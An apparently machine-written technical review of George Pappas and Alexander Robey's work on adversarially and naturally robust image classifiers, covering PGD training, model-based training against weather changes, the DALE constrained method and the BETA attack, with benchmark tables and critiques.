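# George J. Pappas on adversarially and probabilistically robust deep learning

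## Adversarial training and where Pappas's work departs from it

George J. Pappas is a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania. Between 2020 and 2022 he co-wrote three papers on robust deep learning, the study of neural networks that keep working when something disturbs their inputs. For example, an attacker may alter an image to cause an error, or snow may fall in front of a camera. The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which trains it on inputs altered to be as hard as possible. Each paper changes a different part of that method. Alexander Robey, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, led most of the work.

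### Ordinary and adversarial training

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. The networks in these papers take an image x, represented as a list of numbers, and return a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. Training sets the network's weights θ, the millions of adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, using a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

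Ordinary training, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ ℓ( f(xₙ; θ), yₙ )

Here f(xₙ; θ) is the network's output on the n-th image. Networks trained this way can be very accurate on new images of the same kind, but a tiny change to an image often makes them fail. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their respective co-authors reported this weakness in 2013. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered input that is close to the original under a stated measure of distance but that the network puts in a different, wrong class. The perturbation δ is the change made to the original input.

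Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. If Δ is the set of allowed perturbations, the problem becomes:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(xₙ + δ; θ), yₙ )

This is one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the most harmful δ for each image with the weights held fixed. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. If Δ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula reduces to ordinary training. Otherwise Δ defines what "robust" means, and the designer has to choose it before training starts. Most work on images uses a small box, which lets each number in the image change by at most a fixed amount.

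### One step of PGD

Nobody can try every perturbation in such a box, so the inner problem calls for a search. The usual one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues applied to adversarial training in 2017. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, describe it as the repeated application of one update:

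δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign(g) ]

The gradient g holds one entry for each number in the image: the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function reduces each entry to +1 or −1, η is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves δ back to the nearest point of Δ whenever a step has left the set. (Despite the word "descent", the steps climb the loss.)

The 2021 experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The box has a half-width of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a perturbation can change a colour value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. A change this small is hard to see, but a perturbation can shift all 3,072 values at once, and many small shifts can add up to a large change in the network's output.

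Suppose the search starts at δ = 0 with a step size of 2/255, and the gradient at the value of 120 is +0.004. The step uses only the gradient's sign, so the value rises by the full 2 units to 122. A neighbouring value with a gradient of −0.7 falls by only 2 units, although the loss is far more sensitive to it. Ignoring the gradient's size makes sense for a box because, as long as the loss is roughly linear, it rises fastest when every value moves as far as the step permits in whichever direction increases the loss.

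The straight-line approximation is accurate only near the point where the gradient was computed, so the search computes a new gradient at the altered image and repeats the update. If the gradient's sign stays positive, a value of 120 becomes 128 after four steps. A fifth step would give 130, which is outside the box, so the projection returns it to 128. Projecting onto a box means clipping each number separately.

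For PGD training on CIFAR-10, Robey and his co-authors ran ten of these steps on each image before each weight update. In the appendix to *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, they report that one pass through the training data took 28.1 seconds with ordinary training and 287.9 seconds with PGD training. The tenfold increase is about what one would expect from ten extra gradient computations per image.

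### The price in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of undisturbed test images that a network classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Robey and colleagues measured both in 2021 for a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. After ordinary training, its clean accuracy was 94.0%, but its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 0.01%, or one image in a test set of 10,000. After PGD training, the same type of network reached 83.8% clean accuracy and 48.1% accuracy under the attack.

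So PGD training added 48 points of adversarial accuracy at a cost of about 10 points of clean accuracy, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. The exchange is gradual. In their appendix the authors varied the number of PGD steps during training and tested every network against the same 20-step attack:

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
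|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 92.9 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 90.9 | 36.6 |
| 3 | 87.7 | 41.5 |
| 5 | 83.6 | 47.9 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| 20 | 83.0 | 48.3 |

Nearly all of the change happens in the first five steps. This is probably partly because a search that starts from zero and takes steps of 2/255 needs four steps to reach the edge of the box, so a network trained with one or two steps has in effect trained against a smaller box. Once the search can reach the whole box, further steps add almost no robustness and reduce clean accuracy only slightly.

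*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a possible reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Ordinary training has to find a boundary that separates two sets of points, while adversarial training also has to keep the entire box around each point on the correct side. Where boxes from different classes crowd together, the boundary must bend around them, and it may then misclassify ordinary points that a simpler boundary would have classified correctly.

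### The authors' other complaints

Pappas and his coauthors object in both the 2021 and the 2022 paper that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. They also object that PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, or even one close to it. The loss of a deep network is not concave in δ, so it can have many separate peaks, and a method that only climbs may stop at a low one. Gradient methods work well in practice for training the weights, even though that problem is not convex, and researchers attribute much of this success to the very large number of weights. The search for δ has far fewer variables, one for each number in the image, and lacks this advantage. Practitioners therefore add random starting points, repeated restarts and other heuristics.

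Training against a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. The 2021 experiments also covered MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a larger box of half-width 0.3. A network trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step instead of several, classified 98.1% of test images correctly under a one-step attack but only 13.0% under a ten-step PGD attack. A network trained with PGD scored 95.5% and 93.1% on the same two tests. Every adversarial accuracy, including the 48.1% on CIFAR-10, is an upper estimate of the true worst-case accuracy, because a better search might find errors that the one used missed.

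The remaining complaint concerns how many examples a learner needs before its average loss on the sample comes close, with high probability, to the lowest loss achievable on the whole population. In 2022, Robey and colleagues cited earlier proofs that, for some families of classifiers, a finite number of examples is enough for ordinary learning, but no finite number is enough for learning that must withstand the worst perturbation.

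This objection is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the proofs establish that such families exist but not that image networks belong to them. The guarantee in the 2021 paper assumes that the average worst-case loss on the training sample approaches its true value as the sample grows, and the paper cites growing evidence that this holds for deep networks. By contrast, the authors' experiments directly show both the falling clean accuracy and the unreliable search.

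The 2020 paper addresses a different problem, which is that the box leaves out most of the image changes that cause errors outdoors. Snow on a traffic sign, for example, changes many pixels by far more than 8/255. In a May 2020 post announcing the paper, shared by the University of Pennsylvania account PennNETS (2020), Pappas wrote: "Deep learning is fragile to natural nuances such as lighting changes."

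### Pappas's part in the three papers

Pappas worked on the control of machines before he turned to neural networks. The US National Science Foundation's 2002 award citation, *George J. Pappas*, credited him with fundamental contributions to hybrid systems theory, the study of systems that combine continuous motion and discrete switching, such as aircraft under computer control. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2024 for work on safety-critical cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machinery that computers run (Wojcik, 2024, *George Pappas Elected to the National Academy of Engineering*).

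Pappas explained his interest in robustness in the abstract of an October 2020 talk, published in Purdue University's *Joint ECE/ICON Seminar in Learning by Prof. George Pappas (UPenn)* (2020). He wrote that driverless-car crashes and adversarial attacks had exposed the brittleness of deep-learning perception, and that in a robot a perception mistake leads to a catastrophic decision. He proposed analysing networks with ideas from robust control, the branch of his field that designs controllers to withstand a range of disturbances. The abstract is about analysing networks rather than training them, and does not give his view of the three training methods.

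*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis that Pappas and Hamed Hassani supervised, collects the three papers on these methods and records who did what. Robey, Hassani and Pappas wrote the 2020 paper. Luiz Chamon joined them for the 2021 and 2022 papers, and Alejandro Ribeiro for the 2021 paper only. According to the thesis, Robey and Chamon formulated the 2021 problem and proved its theorems, and Robey ran the experiments. For the other two papers, Robey formulated the problem, proved the results and ran the experiments. Pappas supervised and co-authored the work, and the arguments in the papers belong to all their authors. The group has since turned to language models, studying prompts that defeat a chatbot's safety training and control theory for robots that language models operate. Pappas describes the work on robots in a lecture abstract, *Control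 for A.I. Safety* (2025).

Pappas and his coauthors departed from adversarial training in three ways, each changing a different part of its formula. In 2020 they replaced the box of small pixel changes with a model of natural variation, a function that redraws a scene under other conditions such as snow. In 2021 they looked for the most robust network among those whose average loss on undisturbed data stays below a set limit. In 2022 they changed how many perturbations a classifier must withstand, requiring correct answers under all but a small share ρ of them.

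## Training on natural changes such as snow and brightness

The 2020 paper keeps the two nested problems of adversarial training, but its inner search works through the model of natural variation, written G(x, δ), instead of adding a small amount to each pixel value. The numbers in δ set the conditions under which G redraws the image x, such as how heavily it snows. Robey and colleagues then look for the weights that solve:

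minimise over θ: (1/N) Σₙ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f( G(xₙ, δ); θ ), yₙ )

With G(x, δ) = x + δ and a small box for Δ, this is exactly the adversarial training problem, so the older method is a special case. A different G changes the shape of the set of allowed images. The box allows very small changes to x in every direction, while a snow model can allow large changes, but only along the few directions that its δ controls.

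The loss compares each prediction with the original label y, so G must never change the class of the object. If G turned one speed limit sign into another, the network would train on wrong labels. Robey states this restriction explicitly in his thesis.

### Known and learned models

Sometimes a formula for G already exists. For image rotation, δ is an angle between 0 and 2π, and G applies the matching rotation matrix. For recolouring the background of a handwritten digit, δ is an amount of red, green and blue, and G sets every nearly black pixel to that colour.

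No formula turns an image of a sunny street into a snowy one, so Pappas and his coauthors learn G from two collections of images, one for each condition. The images need no labels or pairing, so nobody has to photograph the same sign in both kinds of weather. To learn G, they use MUNIT, an image-translation network that Xun Huang and colleagues published in 2018.

MUNIT represents an image by two lists of numbers, a content code for what the scene contains and a style code for the conditions. Each collection of images has its own encoder, which computes the codes, and its own decoder, which rebuilds an image from them. To add snow to a sunny picture, MUNIT computes the picture's content code, draws a new style code at random and passes both to the snowy collection's decoder. Different style codes give different snowy versions.

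Several losses train these networks together. One penalises differences between an image and its reconstruction. Others require that encoding a translated image recovers the content and style codes that produced it, which discourages the decoder from altering the scene. For each collection, another network learns to tell translated images from real ones, and the decoder learns to make them harder to tell apart.

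Once this training ends, G stays fixed and the style code serves as δ. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, δ has eight numbers, each between −1 and 1, while the image has 150,528 values. Because δ has so few numbers, random draws are a practical way to search its possible values.

### MRT, MAT and MDA

Pappas and his coauthors propose three training algorithms, each with a setting k. All three also train on the original image, and its loss normally counts as much as the loss on one altered image.

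- **Model-based robust training (MRT)** draws k random values of δ and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- **Model-based adversarial training (MAT)** starts from δ = 0 and takes k steps of PGD on the conditions instead of the pixels, which requires a G that has gradients.
- **Model-based data augmentation (MDA)** draws k random values of δ and trains on all k altered images.

MDA therefore minimises an average over conditions, while MRT and MAT approximate the maximum in the formula. The usual settings were k = 10 for MRT and MAT and k = 3 for MDA.

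MRT's approximation is weaker than its description suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the algorithm draws a separate δ for each image in a batch, typically 64 images, and adds up the losses. It repeats this k times and keeps the set of draws with the highest total, rather than the worst draw for each image. Hard draws for some images offset easy draws for others, so the totals differ little. If the losses were independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten totals would exceed the average by about 0.2 standard deviations per image, compared with about 1.5 if the worst draw were chosen separately for each image. MRT as written is thus much closer to MDA than to a true worst-case method.

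Searching harder also brought little benefit. In one test, networks trained on dim images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, had to classify bright ones. As k rose from 1 to 20, MRT's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.2%, while MDA's fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. MAT's fell from 81.9% to 79.9%, with a low of 75.6% at five steps. In his thesis experiments, Robey found that MRT generally did better with one draw, which involves no selection, than with ten. He suggested that the variety of conditions may matter more than their difficulty, and that MAT often does worse because it searches only near its starting point. If so, the benefit comes more from having a good G than from the maximum that connects the method to adversarial training.

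### Road signs in worsening weather

The paper's most direct test of severe weather uses CURE-TSR, a set of road-sign images with weather and camera effects at levels from 0 (none) to 5 (most severe). For each effect, the authors learned G from unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2. They trained a classifier with MRT on labelled level-0 images and tested it at levels 3 to 5. The ordinary and PGD-trained networks had labelled images from both level 0 and level 2, so they had more label information than MRT. At level 5 the accuracies were:

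| Effect | Ordinary training (%) | PGD training (%) | MRT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Loss of colour | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

At level 5, MRT beat the better baseline by 8.9 points on snow and 16.7 on haze. At level 3, which was close to the baselines' training data, it led by only 1.5 points on snow and 0.1 on haze. The method helped most when conditions were furthest from the training data, which is the case of interest.

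Robey's thesis contains another version of this experiment, in which every classifier trained on the same images from levels 0 and 1. The gap on level-5 snow still averaged close to 15 points, though the gains on rain were modest. This suggests that the advantage does not depend on how the paper split the data. Both versions are limited by their use of CURE-TSR, whose weather was generated by software.

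### The ImageNet-C test and its failed baseline

ImageNet-C adds artificial snow, fog and other corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs. Robey and colleagues learned G for each corruption from ten classes of objects, then trained and tested classifiers on 50 different classes. This tested whether G had learned the corruption itself and not just how it looks on particular objects. They compared MDA with ordinary training and with AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that blends several random image operations.

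| Corruption | Ordinary training (%) | AugMix (%) | MDA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.10 | 31.1 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.72 | 50.0 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.56 | 53.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 |

MDA was more accurate than ordinary training on every corruption, and nearly twice as accurate on brightness. The comparison with AugMix is much less informative because AugMix scored below the 2% expected from random guessing among 50 classes on snow, contrast and brightness. Its top-five accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses, was between 5.2% and 8.3% on these corruptions, also below the 10% expected from guessing.

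The paper describes these scores as a drop in AugMix's accuracy. But if AugMix had merely failed to help, it would have scored close to ordinary training, and even a useless classifier should score about 2%. A fault in the baseline, such as failed training or mismatched class labels, is more likely. On fog and frost, where AugMix evidently worked, it scored higher than MDA on one and lower on the other. The table supports the claim that MDA improves on ordinary training, but not that it improves on good data augmentation.

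MDA also had an advantage that AugMix lacked, because its G had learned from examples of the very corruption in the test.

### A later comparison on bright house numbers

The advantage was reversed when Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres compared the same methods on SVHN in *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift* (2024). They trained five networks per method on dim images and tested them on images brightened with a standard software transform. AugMix used this transform during training, while MRT, MAT and MDA used a G that Robey's group had already trained.

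| Training method | Accuracy on dim images (%) | Accuracy on very bright images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 44.3 |
| PGD training | 89.4 | 50.7 |
| Random brightening | 87.3 | 77.7 |
| AugMix | 88.9 | 82.6 |
| MDA | 83.9 | 78.4 |
| MRT | 86.3 | 79.8 |
| MAT | 87.7 | 80.3 |

An outside group confirmed the main effect, finding that all three model-based methods raised accuracy on very bright images by more than 34 points over ordinary training. AugMix did even better, but it had the advantage of using the same transform as the test. Random brightening had the same advantage but scored slightly below all three model-based methods, which suggests that the learned G was a reasonable substitute for the exact formula.

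Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also replaced G with AugMix in MRT, so that the algorithm selected the hardest of several AugMix images. Accuracy was 82.7%, almost identical to AugMix alone. They found that no method was clearly best overall. But MAT's results varied least between training runs, by 0.2 points against 2.1 for MDA, and its confidence matched its accuracy most closely. They took this as some evidence for optimising δ instead of drawing it at random.

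### How much depends on G

The quality of G limits what any of these algorithms can achieve. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one contrast model at eight points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 steps, and ran MRT with each. The earliest copy produced noise, and the resulting classifier was about as accurate as one from ordinary training. Later copies gave more realistic images and more accurate classifiers. The researchers acknowledge that a learned G is not guaranteed to reflect real conditions.

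A good G can work for more than one dataset. MRT with a brightness model learned from German road signs raised accuracy on darkened CURE-TSR signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. Feeding the output of one model into another lets the pair handle two changes at once. For contrast and fog together, this raised accuracy from 8.4% to 23.2%, though most images were still misclassified.

Every use of a learned G requires example images of the new condition, or of a milder form of it, so someone must know in advance which change to prepare for. This matters for whether the results would carry over to ordinary photographs, which can differ from the training data in many ways at once.

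### From artificial corruptions to natural ones

Robey and colleagues call artificial variation "an effective proxy" where natural data are missing. In 2020, Taori, Dave and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluating 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions used software-altered images, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources. Networks that were more robust to the artificial changes were often little or no more robust to the natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main exception, but it still left most of the accuracy gap.

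Taori and colleagues also argued that a robustness score should take account of accuracy on the standard test set, because a network may do better on altered images only because it is more accurate overall. They therefore measured how far each network's accuracy on shifted images exceeded the level predicted by its standard accuracy. The road-sign and ImageNet-C results above can't be corrected this way because those tables omit standard accuracy. The 2024 comparison includes it. In that comparison, the model-based networks were no better than ordinary ones on dim images, or only marginally better, but their gains on bright images were real gains in robustness.

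The 2020 survey tested networks trained with adversarial training, data augmentation and other existing techniques, so its findings apply to MRT, MAT and MDA only by analogy. Some of the model-based experiments do use unaltered photographs. Those on SVHN and the German road signs used existing images sorted by average pixel value or contrast. After ordinary training on dim road signs, a network classified 40.3% of the bright ones correctly, against 50.4% with MRT, 48.3% with MDA and 64.8% with MAT. In this case, G had learned from unlabelled bright signs. These results show that the method can help with a natural change when the change is in a single, known property and examples are available. The shifts between photograph collections in the survey are not so simple to describe, and it is unclear what pair of image collections one would use to learn G for them.

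*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021), the group's sequel, comes closer to that problem by studying classifiers that learn from several sources of data, such as hospitals, and must then work at a source absent from training. Here G redraws a tissue image as another hospital would have recorded it. The method requires the network to give the same prediction before and after the change, f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every source e, instead of searching for the worst version. Robey and colleagues turn this requirement into a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, an approach they also use to limit the loss on undisturbed data. The theory assumes that hospitals differ only in how their images look, and that the relation between tissue and diagnosis stays the same. The paper reports gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods across several benchmarks,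 including real hospital images. One benchmark, a set of coloured digits, violates the assumption because the colours depend on the labels, yet the method still gave the best results there.

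## Maximising robustness under a limit on clean loss

In 2021, Pappas and his coauthors returned to studying small pixel changes. To protect clean accuracy, they added a constraint to adversarial training that keeps the average loss on undisturbed images, or clean loss, at or below c.

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y )

subject to: average over (x, y) of ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) ≤ c

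The averages cover the whole population of images, not just the training sample. The limit c is a loss, not an accuracy. With cross-entropy, a network that gave the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every image would have a clean loss of 0.8. One that gave each of ten classes equal probability would have a clean loss of 2.3.

Two earlier methods, TRADES and MART, minimise a weighted sum of separate loss terms, with the weight chosen in advance. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Pappas and his coauthors object that the right weight depends on the network and the data. They also argue that classical theory covers only the weighted sum, so either term may be higher on new images than in training.

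### From one worst perturbation to a distribution

The inner maximum is equivalent to a set of constraints. Each image is assigned a number t, which must satisfy ℓ(δ) ≤ t for every δ in Δ, where ℓ(δ) is the loss at x + δ. The smallest t that meets every constraint is the worst-case loss. The problem is "semi-infinite" because the network has finitely many weights but must satisfy infinitely many constraints, one for each perturbation.

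Lagrangian duality attaches a multiplier λ(δ) ≥ 0 to each constraint and adds the violations to the objective. For one image this gives:

t + ∫ λ(δ) [ℓ(δ) − t] dδ = t · (1 − ∫ λ(δ) dδ) + ∫ λ(δ) ℓ(δ) dδ

Since t can be any number, minimising over it gives minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to 1. They must therefore form a probability density over perturbations, and what remains is the average loss under that density. The task is now to find the density with the highest average loss. This problem is linear in λ, however many peaks the loss has. The authors derive the solution

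λ(δ) = [ℓ(δ) − τ]₊ / γ

where [z]₊ is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Perturbations with a loss below the threshold τ are never drawn, and γ makes the density integrate to 1.

Suppose Δ consists of four cells of volume 1, with losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Raising τ moves probability towards the worst cell:

| Sampling rule | Probability of each cell | Average loss | Sum of squared probabilities |
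|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| In proportion to loss (τ = 0) | 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 2.33 | 0.39 |
| τ = 1 | 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 2.67 | 0.56 |
| τ = 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |

Sampling reaches the true maximum here because the highest loss fills a whole cell, but it does not when the loss has a single sharp peak. For example, if δ is a number between −1 and 1 and the loss is 3(1 − |δ|), the average loss under the density is 2 + τ/3 for any τ from 0 up to but not including 3. That is 2.67 at τ = 2 and 2.97 at τ = 2.9, but at τ = 3 the density formula is zero everywhere and no longer defines a density. The average loss can therefore get arbitrarily close to the maximum but never reach it, so the claimed equivalence with adversarial training holds only as a limit.

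The proof in the appendix does not cover this case because it starts by assuming that a best density exists. For such a density, ∫ λ(δ)² dδ would be finite. This integral measures how concentrated the density is and corresponds to the last column of the table. The authors add an upper bound on it as a constraint, and γ comes from the multiplier for that bound. The formula therefore exactly solves the problem with this limit on concentration. The tightest possible bound allows only uniform sampling, and loosening it moves the solution towards the worst case.

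Pappas and his co-authors conclude that finding worst-case perturbations is not essential to solving the robust problem. This is formally true, but if the average loss under a density is close to a sharp maximum, the density must put nearly all its probability near the worst perturbation, so sampling from it is about as hard as finding that perturbation.

### The DALE algorithm

Nobody knows the right τ and γ for a given image, so the authors' algorithm, DALE (dual adversarial learning), aims for the simpler distribution with τ = 0. It uses Langevin Monte Carlo, a sampling method that climbs the logarithm of a density while adding random noise, so that it explores instead of settling on one peak. Training repeats three steps:

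1. For each image, start at δ = 0 and repeat δ ← Π[ δ + η · sign(g + σξ) ]. Here g is the gradient of the logarithm of the loss, ξ is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise.
2. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images plus ν times the loss on the originals.
3. After a pass through the data, change the multiplier ν by a small step size times (clean loss − c), but never let it fall below zero.

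If the clean loss is 1.3 and the limit is 0.8, a step size of 0.001 raises ν by 0.0005. In the plotted run, the clean loss began above the limit, so ν rose. After several passes the network met the limit and ν began to fall, so training could concentrate on robustness.

Without noise, step 1 is a PGD step, because taking the logarithm of a positive loss does not change the sign of its gradient. The CIFAR-10 experiments used σ = 0.0001 because larger values made the networks less robust. Noise this weak alters a step only where the gradient is close to zero. DALE was therefore nearly PGD in these experiments, so its results are little evidence that sampling perturbations works better than searching for the worst one.

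In the experiments, DALE also used a different loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, for both the search and the robust term, as TRADES does. It measures how much the network's prediction on the altered image differs from its prediction on the original, without using the label. A network that made the same prediction for every image would have zero divergence, so only the limit on clean loss makes the network learn the classes.

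### What the guarantee assumes

The authors also prove that solving the dual problem on N training images nearly solves the population problem. With high probability, the two optimal values differ by at most

Mα + (1 + ν̄) · max(ζ_R, ζ_N)

and at least one solution has a population clean loss of no more than c + ζ_N. M limits how quickly the loss changes with the network's output, and ν̄ is the larger of the optimal multipliers for the sample and the population. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the network's output, and it makes three assumptions:

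- For any two networks, some network in the family matches any weighted average of their outputs to within α.
- At least one network meets the clean-loss limit with room to spare.
- For every setting of the weights, the average clean loss on the sample is within ζ_N of its population value, and the average worst-case loss is within ζ_R. Both errors shrink as N grows.

Most of the difficulty lies in ζ_R, because classical results support the assumption about clean loss for deep networks but do not extend to worst-case loss. A strict limit on clean loss also weakens the guarantee, because the upper bound on the population multiplier is proportional to 1/c. The theorem concerns exact solutions with the true maximum over δ, which DALE does not compute.

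### Results on CIFAR-10

Pappas and his co-authors tested DALE, TRADES and MART on ResNet-18 in the same way as PGD training. They also ran DALE with ν fixed to see whether adjusting it matters.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| MART | 78.9 | 49.8 |
| DALE, c = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, c = 0.7 | 85.3 | 50.3 |
| DALE, c = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
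| DALE, c = 1.1 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| DALE, ν fixed at 0.2 | 86.8 | 49.3 |
| DALE, ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

With limits from 0.7 to 1.1, DALE beat TRADES and MART on both measures, and a pass through the data took about 422 seconds, the same as with TRADES. The paper reports two of the results inconsistently. Its main table labels the 51.7% result c = 1.0, while the text and appendix give 1.1, and an appendix table gives clean accuracy at c = 0.8 as 83.8% instead of 85.0%. The headline claim of more than 85% clean accuracy and more than 50% accuracy under attack still holds at c = 0.7.

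The limit changes where a network falls on the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, but does not remove the trade-off. At c = 0.1, clean accuracy was 93.0%, only a percentage point below that of ordinary training, but accuracy under attack was 1.5%.

The runs with fixed ν don't establish Pappas and his coauthors' conclusion that DALE's robustness depends on adapting ν. Fixing ν at 0.1 gave better results on both measures than adapting it with c = 0.5. The adaptive runs with higher limits were more robust than any fixed run, but lost some clean accuracy. Robustness also rose as the fixed ν fell from 1.0 to 0.1, the lowest value tested, so a smaller value might have matched the robustness of those adaptive runs.

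Most of DALE's advantage in clean accuracy over TRADES probably comes from some difference in implementation rather than the constraint. TRADES minimises the clean loss plus 6 times the KL term, which is equivalent to DALE's objective with ν fixed at 1/6. But TRADES had a clean accuracy of 80.7%, while DALE had 86.4% with ν fixed at 0.1 and 86.8% with ν fixed at 0.2. All three were about equally robust.

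The designer must still tune the limit, c. The most robust ResNet-18 had c = 1.1, but the larger ResNet-50 was most robust at c = 0.6 and became less robust at higher values. However, c has a clearer meaning than a penalty weight because it is the maximum clean loss the designer will accept.

### Why PGD alone is a weak test

The attack in these tests closely resembles the one in training, so a good score may not carry over to other attacks. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to make testing more reliable. It combines four attacks and has no settings for the tester to choose. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), they ran it on 49 published defences and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

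The 2021 paper reports no AutoAttack scores for DALE. Under PGD, DALE led TRADES by half a point at c = 0.8, and a stronger attack can easily change a ranking that close.

### An attack that aims at errors

Pappas and his coauthors later argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) that PGD usually maximises the wrong quantity, cross-entropy. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender can therefore limit the error by minimising cross-entropy, but an attacker who maximises it is not guaranteed to increase the error.

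Their example has ten classes. Suppose one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11 and each of the others with about 0.099, so the network is still right but its cross-entropy loss is 2.2. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the network wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

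The paper's attack, BETA (best targeted attack), instead maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An input is misclassified exactly when this margin is positive. BETA runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. In training, the defender then minimises cross-entropy on that perturbation. The method is called "non-zero-sum" because the attacker and defender have different objectives. Like PGD, BETA is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

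When used to test nine robust networks from other groups, BETA gave accuracies within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, with 30 steps against AutoAttack's 100 steps and five restarts. BETA has the advantage of a simple derivation, but a targeted version of PGD, which is one of AutoAttack's components, also ran for 30 steps and came equally close or slightly closer on all nine networks.

Robey and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks with BETA and tested them with five attacks. These included APGD, a form of PGD that adapts its step size and is part of AutoAttack, but not the full AutoAttack. Since every attack gives an upper estimate, the lowest of the five scores is the most informative:

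| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Under 10-step PGD (%) | Lowest of five attacks (%) | Lowest of five, end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.7 | 46.7 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| TRADES | 81.6 | 47.9 | 43.3 | 41.0 |
| MART | 78.8 | 49.1 | 44.8 | 41.1 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The first three columns of scores are for the best version of each network, chosen on separate validation images. Under 10-step PGD, the network trained with 10 steps of BETA scores lowest of the five, but under the strongest attack it beats those trained with PGD and TRADES. Between these two tests, accuracy falls by 4.5 points for TRADES and 3.1 for PGD training, which reverses their order. Differences of a point or two under PGD, including most of those that favour DALE, are therefore unreliable.

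The last column shows robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls as training continues. Accuracy fell by about four points with PGD training and hardly at all with BETA. The authors attribute the difference to their choice of attack loss. The fall also suggests that worst-case loss on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can be a poor predictor of worst-case loss on new images, which is relevant to the 2021 guarantee.

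### The current record

Much larger networks have since beaten all of these scores. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust network at 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary network, so the trade-off that DALE addresses has narrowed but not disappeared.

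That record comes from a change made after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes an adversarially trained network and replaces small variations in its internal values with their mean, which blocks some of the signal that an attacker exploits. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and barely changed clean accuracy.

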